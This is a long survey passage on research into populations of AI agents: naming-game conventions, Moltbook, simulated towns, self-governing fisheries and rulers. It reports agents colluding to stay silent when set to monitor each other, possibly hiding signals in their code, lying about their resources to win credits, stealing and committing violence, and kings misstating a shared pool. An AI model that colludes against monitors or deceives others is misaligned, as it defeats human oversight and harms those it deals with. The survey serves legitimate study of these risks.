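Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about the cooperation in their simulations, mainly because a company might use AI agents to check one another's work. Suppose each agent would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would do better if neither reported anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping quiet, and the company wants both agents to defect by reporting each other.

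A proof that the other agent will cooperate doesn't show who loses from the cooperation, and the programs in these studies don't refer to the payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control how much agents can learn about one another, but nobody can do that on an open network. Where someone can, hiding the agents' programs from each other would also prevent the honest deals that transparency makes possible.

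Another option is to let outsiders read the programs too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators and security teams could inspect published code more easily than a neural network. The company, as well as the partner agent, could see a rule such as "report nothing if the other agent will report nothing". The danger is greatest when agents can read each other's code but the people affected can't. Public code would make the simplest conspiracies easy to find, though agents might still hide a signal in some harmless-looking detail.

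### What transparency costs in independence

An agent's published program is useful to a partner only if the agent can't abandon it. An agent that binds itself this way can't reconsider, even if it learns something new before the deal is complete. It keeps some autonomy because it chooses which program to publish, but it has to make that choice in advance.

If an agent's owner can overrule it halfway through a deal, its published program doesn't determine what will happen. The partner then needs the owner to be bound too, or to be unable to overrule the agent on that one decision. Trust between agents can therefore conflict with human control, because an off-switch that protects the owner makes the agent's commitments less certain.

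Openness can also weaken an agent in bargaining. If a buyer's program shows the most the buyer would pay, a seller can charge exactly that. The buyer would do better to publish only the part that deals with keeping agreements and hide its price limit, provided the seller can check the published part without seeing the rest.

Finally, agents that can read each other's code can make demands about it. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program, however arbitrary. A large group of agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an off-switch, or with any agent that has one. An agent that needed their business would have to rewrite itself to comply, even though none of them could order it to.

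## Does social order arise among agents left to themselves?

If many agents made the same demand, such as that every agent have an off-switch, it would amount to a rule that nobody had issued. But the agents would first have to settle on the same demand, although each deals with only a few others at a time. The simplest rule that can spread through such dealings is a convention, a pattern of behavior that each agent follows because the others do. Examples are driving on the left and using a particular word for a particular thing.

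### How a convention forms

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language-model agents can produce a convention by playing the naming game. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, including its partners' choices. It was instructed to maximise its own points and was not told that it belonged to a population. It therefore had a reason to agree with its current partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

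If new agents choose at random, they match only about once in ten meetings. In the experiment, several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one became dominant. Populations on three of the four models agreed on a single letter by round 15, while those on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement in about as many rounds, and populations that could choose among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

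Once everyone uses the same letter, an agent that switches alone loses 50 points in each meeting instead of gaining 100. Agreement on any letter is therefore an equilibrium, and no agent has a reason to break the convention even though nobody enforces it.

Ashery and colleagues studied how agents come to agree on a letter in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, and agents running on Llama 3.1. After its first meeting, an agent kept its letter 99% of the time if the meeting succeeded and switched 97% of the time if it failed. But when both agents in a failed meeting switch, they swap letters, so each letter has as many users as before. The totals can change more once agents have longer memories. An agent that had already succeeded with a letter was less likely to drop it after a failure, and a common letter brings more successes than a rare one. A letter that gets slightly ahead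 by chance can therefore keep gaining users.

### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though all were equally good. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations consistently settled on A because nearly every agent picked A in its first meeting. But when the choice was between Q and M, new Llama 3.1 agents had no measurable preference, picking M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices. By the third meeting they were picking M 56% of the time, and populations went on to favour it as their convention.

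The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. The table shows how often an agent chose its original letter in its third meeting.

| First two meetings | Agents that began with M | Agents that began with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with the original letter, then failed with it | 16% | 6% |
| Failed with the original letter, switched, and failed again | 85% | 45% |

The two columns differ because the agents did not treat the letters alike. This difference appears only in agents that have already met others, so a test of new agents would not reveal it. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as single ones. The favoured letters also varied from model to model, so a population's convention can depend on who built the model, even if the builder never chose that convention.

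### Overturning a convention

The researchers tested how firmly agents held to a convention by taking populations that had long agreed on one of two letters and adding "committed" agents that always used the other. With these payoffs, an agent that calculated its best reply would switch only if it expected more than half of its partners to use the new letter. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure, for Llama 3, is about one agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the threshold for groups of people was about 25%.

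A few agents willing to accept losses can therefore change a convention even if it is an equilibrium. This matters little when the choice is between two letters, but if the convention determined which payment service agents used, the owner of one service might find it worthwhile to run some such agents.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, and every population ran on a single model, so it is unclear how agents from different developers would do together. The game also has no conflict of interest, because both agents in a pair want their choices to match. The experiment therefore shows that agents can choose among equilibria without a leader, but not that they would keep a rule each of them would gain by breaking, such as a speed limit.

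### Rules fixed in advance

A designer could instead build the same rules into all the agents before they start. The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in the 1990s and called the rules social laws. Each law forbids certain actions in certain situations.

Their main example is traffic, in which many robots must move around a grid of squares without colliding. One law makes every robot follow the same loop through all the squares, moving one square per step in the same direction, so that no two can collide. But on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot needs 99 steps to reach the square just behind it, so Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed more complicated laws with shorter routes. They proved that finding a law that prevents collisions and still lets every robot get where it is going is computationally hard in general.

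The rule about which fork to pick up first, which ended the deadlocks among the dining agents, is a social law in this sense. Such a law works from the first move, whereas a convention forms only after many failed meetings. Agents in the naming game lost a few points when meetings failed, but robots learning which side to pass on would crash. A social law can also work when agents would gain by breaking it, as with a speed limit, because the agents are unable to break it.

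These advantages depend on someone who can build the law into every agent and has foreseen the situations the agents will meet. On an open network nobody can build a law into every agent, although the developer of a popular model could build it into many. Those agents would still need some way to reach an understanding with agents from other developers.

### Moltbook

Agents have also worked out rules about who may do what. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated came to have coordinators and conventions about ownership and vetoes.

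The largest open population of agents so far is on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the network's first eight months, up to 6 October. These came from about 185,000 agents in about 33,000 communities.

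Many patterns on Moltbook resemble those on human forums. Most posts get little attention, while a few attract huge discussions. Most posting happens in a few communities. The rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, so a ten-hour-old post gets about a tenth as many per hour as a one-hour-old post. Other researchers had found a similar decline on Twitter.

Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and none accounted for the difference. Discussions on Moltbook also stay shallow as they grow. They gain more direct replies to the original post, but their chains of replies hardly get longer. In discussions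 with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had only three comments.

These regularities are a weak kind of order. When a feed ranks posts by score, popular posts get more readers and become more popular still, whether the readers are people or programs. Moltbook and Reddit share this design, which may explain some of the similarity. Agents can also produce such patterns without sharing any rules or even paying much attention to one another.

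In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook in its first weeks to see whether taking part changed how agents behaved. They found that the agents paid each other little attention. To track what the agents were writing about, they converted the meaning of each post into a list of numbers. After the initial rush, the average barely changed from one day to the next. But individual posts remained very different from one another, and new phrases kept appearing while old ones died out, so the agents weren't growing more alike.

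The agents also did not adapt to feedback from the community or to the agents they talked with, which Li and colleagues call "interaction without influence". What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its model or its original prompt. No agent kept a leading position for long. The agents did not agree on which members were influential, and they relied on invented references when they discussed it.

This is very different from the naming game, where copies of a model quickly came to agree. Agents in that game could see their partners' recent choices and lost points whenever they didn't match. An agent on Moltbook loses little by ignoring the others. Li and colleagues blame the lack of a shared social memory, but the lack of any need to agree may matter as much. Their data also cover only the first weeks, so they can't show whether the agents influenced each other more later.

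Moltbook is also less of a free population than its size suggests. Only about 12% of its more than 1.5 million registered agents ever posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which estimated that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. The platform had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. Someone with 88 agents could give them all the same opinion and have them vote for one another, and other users might mistake this for spontaneous agreement.

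The number of agents active each week also fell by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000 during the launch, although those that remained were still writing about 10,000 posts a day in October. An agent posts only as long as someone runs it, so the drop may reflect owners losing interest rather than any breakdown among the agents.

### Five towns

Agents on Moltbook can do little to each other beyond arguing and voting. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put agents for 15 days in simulated towns where they could also help, rob or hurt one another. Earlier simulations of this kind were short. In Project Sid (2024), for instance, agents in the video game Minecraft took up specialised roles of their own accord, but the run lasted four hours.

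Five towns of ten agents each had the same roles, rules and starting resources, and only the models differed. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of the four.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also give credits away or steal them. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software allows all three. At the town hall, agents can propose new rules or sanctions, which pass if 70% of the agents support them.

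The researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells AI agents to businesses. The crime totals below count punches, thefts and acts of arson, and come from the company's own account, *Emergence World*. Most of the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
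| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | None cast |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |

The percentages in the last column are probably shares of votes. Emergence AI describes the 98% for the Claude town that way, although Gizmodo calls the percentages shares of proposals. Akkil and colleagues give a lower figure for the mixed town, around 55% or less.

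Crime alone doesn't explain which towns died out. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day, yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died. An agent can die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the others, so crime kills only indirectly, for example when a thief takes the credits the victim needs to recharge. The GPT-5-mini town was almost free of crime, but its agents failed to do what was needed to stay alive.

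Trouble began in the Grok town within hours. One agent, Blackbox, punched another, Anchor, which punched back within the same minute. About an hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Retaliation only led to more retaliation, as it can between two tit-for-tat players after one defection.

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity, and added 32 articles to its constitution over the run. Emergence AI sees the 98% approval as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting procedure may have exaggerated the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it, and the town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of fewer than six each. The remaining three agents may often have had no chance to object.

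The Claude agents were also less honest than their clean record suggests. The researchers used a language model to look for possible lies among all the agents' actions, then checked them against the towns' records. They confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent told another that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had some. No other town had as many confirmed lies in total, with 12 in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. But the 18 cases came from about six episodes at most, because an agent would send the same plea to several others. The Claude agents also had far more time to lie than the Grok agents did. Still, they had an obvious motive, since a sympathetic neighbour might give them credits.

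Agents in several towns tried to trade favours and mostly failed. In the Grok town, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two vote purchases, one of which the seller refunded, and no completed bribes. Sometimes the payment never arrived, and sometimes the other agent voted the opposite way or returned the money. The agents had no way to make a deal binding, so it could fail in the same way as the sale between the weather agent and the ferry agent.

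### How far were the towns left to themselves?

The researchers gave each town a five-article constitution and a voting procedure, and a separate software agent carried out the residents' decisions. The Claude town shows that agents can use institutions that someone else designed, which is easier than inventing them.

The researchers also encouraged conflict in their instructions. They told every agent that it could gain influence by writing essays, getting proposals accepted, or asserting dominance physically, such as by punching and intimidation, but added that violence was a crime. They instructed the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and use physical confrontations to create real stakes, and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. Some of the violence may therefore have come from agents playing their assigned roles, although the Claude agents had the same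 instructions and committed no crimes.

The first four towns differed only in their models, so their different outcomes probably come from how the developers trained those models. The peace in the Claude town may come more from Anthropic's training than from anything its residents worked out together. In that case, the training resembles a social law that a designer builds into all the agents, except that agents can abandon a trained habit under pressure.

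Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report figures from only one run of each, which they consider representative. They say the overall outcomes were consistent across runs, but the numbers varied. The models were cheap versions that newer ones have since replaced, so their ranking is of little lasting interest. Emergence AI concludes that autonomous agents need "formally verified safety architectures", and Gizmodo points out that the company sells them.

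### The mixed town

An open network would look more like the fifth town, where agents from several developers lived together. Two of its agents, Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues attribute to particular agents. Emergence AI itself reports a total of 352 crimes, and says that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents pick up the norms of those around them, because the same model behaved differently among different agents. The table shows crimes as a share of all actions.

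| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The fall among the Grok agents is the most striking change. Their new neighbours may have restrained them, but roles could explain part of the fall. Of the three agents involved in the first fights in the Grok town, only Blackbox still ran on Grok in the mixed town, where Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini.

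The evidence that Claude agents learned to misbehave is weak. It consists of three acts by one agent, Kade, out of more than 8,000 by the two Claude agents in the town. After Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and robbed it twice. An agent that had adopted a norm of theft would probably have robbed others too, so this looks more like punishment of a single offender.

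Like the first Claude agent, Lovely, the other one, did research while buildings in the town burned. It published a statistical study of aggression there, with predictions to check later, and cited earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents that had died.

The total number of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint of their own. But according to Emergence AI's account, the total stopped rising when seven of the ten agents had died, so a simpler explanation may be that few agents were left to commit crimes.

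## Can agents govern themselves, or do they need a ruler?

The agents in Emergence World's towns used institutions the researchers had supplied. Agents on an open network would have to create their own, and political theorists have long disagreed about whether a group can do this.

Thomas Hobbes thought that people need a ruler because promises need an enforcer. He proposed that they all agree to hand their right to use force to one person or assembly, the sovereign. Such a sovereign has power over others, whereas an agent can be sovereign merely because nobody can override it. The subjects make this agreement with one another and not with the sovereign, so the sovereign has no promise to break and they have no right to depose it. Hobbes knew that such a ruler might be cruel, but he considered civil war worse. He also thought that a king's interests coincide with his subjects', because a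 king can be rich and strong only if they are. John Locke replied in 1689 that a ruler with unchecked power is more dangerous than the people he is meant to restrain, and compared submitting to one with seeking safety from polecats and foxes among lions.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many groups manage without a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of each fine. Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting communities tended to follow.

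| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| **Fitting rules** | The limits suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more |
| **Collective choice** | Most of the people a rule binds can take part in changing it |
| **Monitoring** | The users, or people who answer to them, check the resource and each other's conduct |
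| **Graduated sanctions** | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones |
| **Dispute resolution** | Users have a quick, cheap way to settle conflicts |
| **Freedom to organise** | Outside authorities let the users make their own rules |
| **Nested groups** | In a large system, small groups govern themselves within larger ones |

These communities still had states above them that could protect them from outsiders. Ostrom's cases are therefore good evidence that the users of a resource can make and enforce their own rules, but weaker evidence about a population with no authority above it. AI agents might also struggle to maintain clear boundaries, because an expelled agent can return under a new name.

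In 2012 the computer scientists Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis translated the first six principles in the table into logical rules that software can follow. The rules determine, for example, which agents are members, who may vote on how to share the resource, and what penalty follows an offence. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. The researchers had written these principles into the system, but with language models, researchers can now test whether agents write workable rules themselves.

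### Submission to a sovereign

An early experiment with language models appeared to support Hobbes. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) put nine GPT-3.5 agents in a world where each had some land and needed one unit of food a day. Agents could farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbed agent could resist or concede, and if it conceded, it became the robber's subordinate and expected protection in return.

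In all four initial runs, every agent eventually came under the same superior. This happened on day 21 in the run that Dai and colleagues describe in most detail. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before the agents shared a superior to 4% afterwards.

The rules of the simulation made this outcome hard to avoid. Each concession permanently reduced the number of independent agents by one, and the agent that conceded brought all its own subordinates with it. Agents could delay the process (those that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average), but they couldn't leave a bad superior or form an alliance of equals. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would prefer a sovereign to governing themselves.

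### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents the means to govern themselves. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends the GovSim fishery, where the fish left in the lake double each month. Each of the five agents now needs 7 tons of fish a month, from its catch or savings, or it starves and leaves the game for good.

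Together the five agents need 35 tons a month. In the setting with plenty, the lake holds up to 100 tons and can supply 50 a month indefinitely. In the tight setting, it holds up to 65 tons and can supply only 32.5 a month, so the agents must save some of the early surplus to cover the shortfall. In the setting with fatal scarcity, it holds up to 56 tons and can supply 28 a month, enough for only four agents.

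After each month's catch, the agents talk and may each propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set the penalty for exceeding the limit, move fish between the agents' accounts and a shared treasury, or expel an agent. Software first tests the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic rule, for instance by creating fish out of nothing, its author gets up to two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every month until the agents repeal or amend it.

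Rehm tested eight models, with five runs per model in each setting. In the comparison runs, the agents could talk but not pass laws. The table shows how often a group reached the twelfth month without anyone starving.

| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | 5% | 5% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

When resources were plentiful, groups succeeded in 30 of 40 runs with laws and 21 of 40 without. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance, and correcting for this raises the probability to 21%. The evidence that self-government helped is therefore suggestive at best. The results also varied by model. With laws, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents improved from no successes in five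 runs to four, while groups of Mistral Small 4 agents fell from three to one.

When scarcity was fatal, only one group in 40 succeeded with laws. The lake could have fed four agents, so expelling one early enough could have saved the rest.

### Why the laws failed at the vote

The agents did think of expulsion. They proposed it often and then voted it down. Rehm classified 2,171 proposals from all three settings.

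| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion only if some later condition is met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Under fatal scarcity, 118 of the expulsion laws named the agents to be expelled on the ballot. Of these, 91 would have expelled at least two agents at once, although some lakes may by then have been too depleted to feed four. The agents to be expelled voted for such laws only 6% of the time, and those that would have stayed did so only 18% of the time, even though the laws might have saved them. Only one of the 91 passed. Its author had included itself among the four agents to be expelled, and three of those four voted for it. That run was the only successful one, and it ended with at most one agent.

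A law that would expel someone only in a future crisis was more likely to pass. It has no immediate effect, so the ballot does not show a victim. To test whether this was the reason, Rehm gave voters several versions of a law from one of the runs. The table shows how often they approved each version.

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Expulsion at once** | 9% | 15% |
| **Expulsion in a later crisis** | 33% | 55% |

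Delay made more difference than anonymity. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version that named no victim mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, and many of them approved the law anyway, so they had not simply overlooked its effect. Naming the future victim lowered approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent. The agents may therefore accept a risk of being expelled more readily than a certainty, much as people may agree to a rule before they know whom it will hurt.

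The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves also depended heavily on their instructions. When scarcity was fatal, they accepted their own immediate expulsion 34% of the time. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. On an open network, principals would write these instructions, and few would tell their agents to give up everything for the group.

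Fair procedure affected the agents' approval of expulsion more than harm did. Approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 points when the agents were told in a note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, because the law met none of these conditions. It fell by only 10 points when they were told that the expelled agent would not survive. This concern for procedure resembles Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, but that principle applies to agents that have broken a rule. When a lake can't feed everyone, an agent that has done nothing wrong may have to leave.

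### A dictator, more reasoning or a reserve

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. In one, a single agent could enact laws without anyone's approval. In another, the agents reasoned at greater length before proposing laws and voting. In the third, the treasury started with 100 tons of fish, though the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the fish. The right-hand column, calculated from Rehm's results for each model, covers every run that reached the twelfth month, even if some agents starved.

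| Condition | Survival without starvation | Average number of agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 1.8 |
| Dictator | 15% | 1.7 |
| More reasoning | 27.5% | 2.2 |
| Starting reserve | 27.5% | 4.3 |

The dictator comes closest to Hobbes's sovereign, because its laws bound everyone and the software prevented anyone from expelling it. Groups under a dictator succeeded in six of 40 runs. The improvement over majority voting could be due to chance, and all six successes came from two of the eight models, four from Qwen 3.5 122B and two from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing the vote helps only if the dictator makes good laws in time, and the dictators enacted slightly fewer laws than the majorities did. Rehm did not test dictators that reasoned at greater length, so it's unclear how well they would have done.

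Groups that reasoned more succeeded as often as groups that started with a reserve, but in very different ways. The groups that reasoned more passed nearly three times as many laws as ordinary groups, and all eleven that succeeded expelled members. They often seem to have shrunk more than necessary, since about two agents remained on average and the lake could feed four. Of the eleven successful groups with a reserve, ten kept all five members. The 100-ton reserve could cover the lake's shortfall of 7 tons a month for over a year.

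A reserve therefore looks like the best of these remedies, although Rehm's agents were given theirs. Real agents would have to build one up while resources were plentiful, and would then need a law against spending it early. Such a law would be easier to pass than one for choosing a victim.

### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines Locke's worry about lions. In it, four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever remains. Taking another $3 therefore earns it $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by 75 cents, for a net gain of 25 cents, while the other three agents lose $2.25 between them.

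In groups of equals, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the other groups, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a "king" may take everything that is left. In another version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted twelve rounds, with five runs for each entry.

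| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate across the eleven models Borah tested fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's perfect record under an honest king, whereas GPT-5 survived under a boss but never under a king. All these models are now out of date, so the overall pattern matters more than how individual models ranked.

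GPT-4o mini answered every test question about the sustainable catch correctly, yet its kings ruined the pool almost immediately, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Their behavior also counts against Hobbes's claim that a king will look after his subjects out of self-interest. The four agents together earned an average of $42 under a GPT-4o mini king before the pool collapsed, compared with $258 each as equals, so the king would have gained by showing restraint. GPT-4o's kings showed restraint for eleven rounds, then took about $75 in the last, when they no longer had any reason to preserve the pool.

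Kings that could lie misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across six models. Most understated it, which could lead the others to take less and leave more for the king. Lying mainly made the division of the money less equal, and did not detectably change how long the pool lasted.

Moving last and seeing the others' choices did some damage, but having no limit did more. Across the six models in the table, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models, the models' behaviour hardly changed, so they were probably not just acting out a stereotype of royalty.

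Still, Borah's king is not much like Hobbes's sovereign. It can take from the pool but can't make laws, punish anyone or stop the others from taking too much. Most of the groups also didn't need a ruler, since they cooperated well as equals. The experiment shows how much harm one agent with unlimited access can do when the others can't talk to it, punish it or replace it. It didn't test whether a ruler could rescue a group that was already failing.

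### Who pays for punishment?

A group without a ruler has to punish offenders itself, which creates another social dilemma. Everyone benefits when a free-rider starts to contribute, but whoever punishes the free-rider bears the burden, so each member would prefer to leave the job to someone else. The official in Törbel had a reason to punish offenders because he kept half of every fine.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens a round and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Contributions grew by 60% before the group's members shared them, so with all seven agents in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token. Members of the group with sanctions received another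 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent this way could add one to another member's total or take three away. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation as a punisher.

The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study. A free-rider here is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

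| Players | Average contribution | Share free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 1.67 times fewer punishments than rewards |

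The ratio for o1-mini is 0.60. Most of the reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary chat models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself produce cooperation. One exception was o3-mini at the medium setting, where no agent free-rode. The models that cooperated best relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Rewarding leaves the group with more tokens than punishing does, because a token spent on a reward goes to another member, while each punishment destroys four tokens in total. But a free-rider that receives no reward still keeps its tokens, so a group that only rewards may have little influence over an agent determined to exploit it.

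Reasoning made free-riding more common here, yet it helped Rehm's agents survive. One likely explanation is that software automatically enforced every law in Rehm's fishery, so an agent that worked out a good rule did not have to use its own resources to uphold it. On an open network, somebody would have to run that software, and the agents would have to be unable to ignore it.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied norms that agents must enforce themselves. Their agents harvest a shared resource without knowing exactly how their actions affect their rewards. They see how well some of their peers are doing, can punish one of them at some loss to themselves, and vote each round on a norm written in ordinary language. Each agent must judge for itself whether another has broken the norm.

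Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues tested the design with simple programmed agents that tended to copy whoever had done best. Cooperation among these agents faded after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15. Copying the most successful agents can also undermine enforcement, because an agent that obeys the norm but never punishes anyone does better than one that gives up some of its own payoff to punish. When the researchers switched to language models, some models sustained cooperation and formed norms much better than others.

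### Leaders with a limited job

A group can give one member authority over a particular task without giving it unlimited power. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this with teams of Claude agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared the teams with a single agent doing the whole job.

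With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the work, so they were less likely to test the finished program or fix dangers they found. These differences statistically accounted for most of the gap.

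Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review one another's work closed the gap with the single agent. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked with three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the whole system's safety requirements. It brought the teams back to the single agent's level with all five models. It also worked best in a second task, recommending news articles, though with one model it closed only part of the gap.

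The safety lead had real authority, but only for one purpose. The team also had a common goal and a manager to appoint the lead, so the result applies more directly to a company's own agents than to free agents with rival principals. Among rivals, an agent with permission to rewrite everyone's code could use that permission to help its own principal.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the GovSim fishery so that rival agents could choose a leader. Each round, candidates with characters ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed plans, and the other agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group, but every agent still decided privately how much to catch. Elected leadership increased the groups' welfare score by 55% and their survival time by 129%. Voters most often chose candidates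 who wanted to maximise the whole group's reward.

Like Borah's lying king, the elected leader had private information. Only the leader saw the true figures for each catch before reporting to the group, and in some runs it was allowed to lie. But it had no special right to take fish, rival candidates could challenge its report, and voters could replace it in the next round. Part of the benefit may also have come from having a common plan, since Faulkner and colleagues gave the leader no power to enforce one.

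Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, measured what happens when an elected leader controls something valuable. In each of their worlds, six agents used up energy every day and could earn more by solving cybersecurity tasks, but there were only three tasks a day. All the worlds held the same kind of election. In half of the worlds in the main comparison, the winner decided who got the tasks. In the other half, the winner was a figurehead and software assigned the tasks at random.

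Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and the gap between rich and poor agents widened. But they also got more done. On average, tasks went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days out of 25, and the longest period any agent spent without work was 1.5 days shorter.

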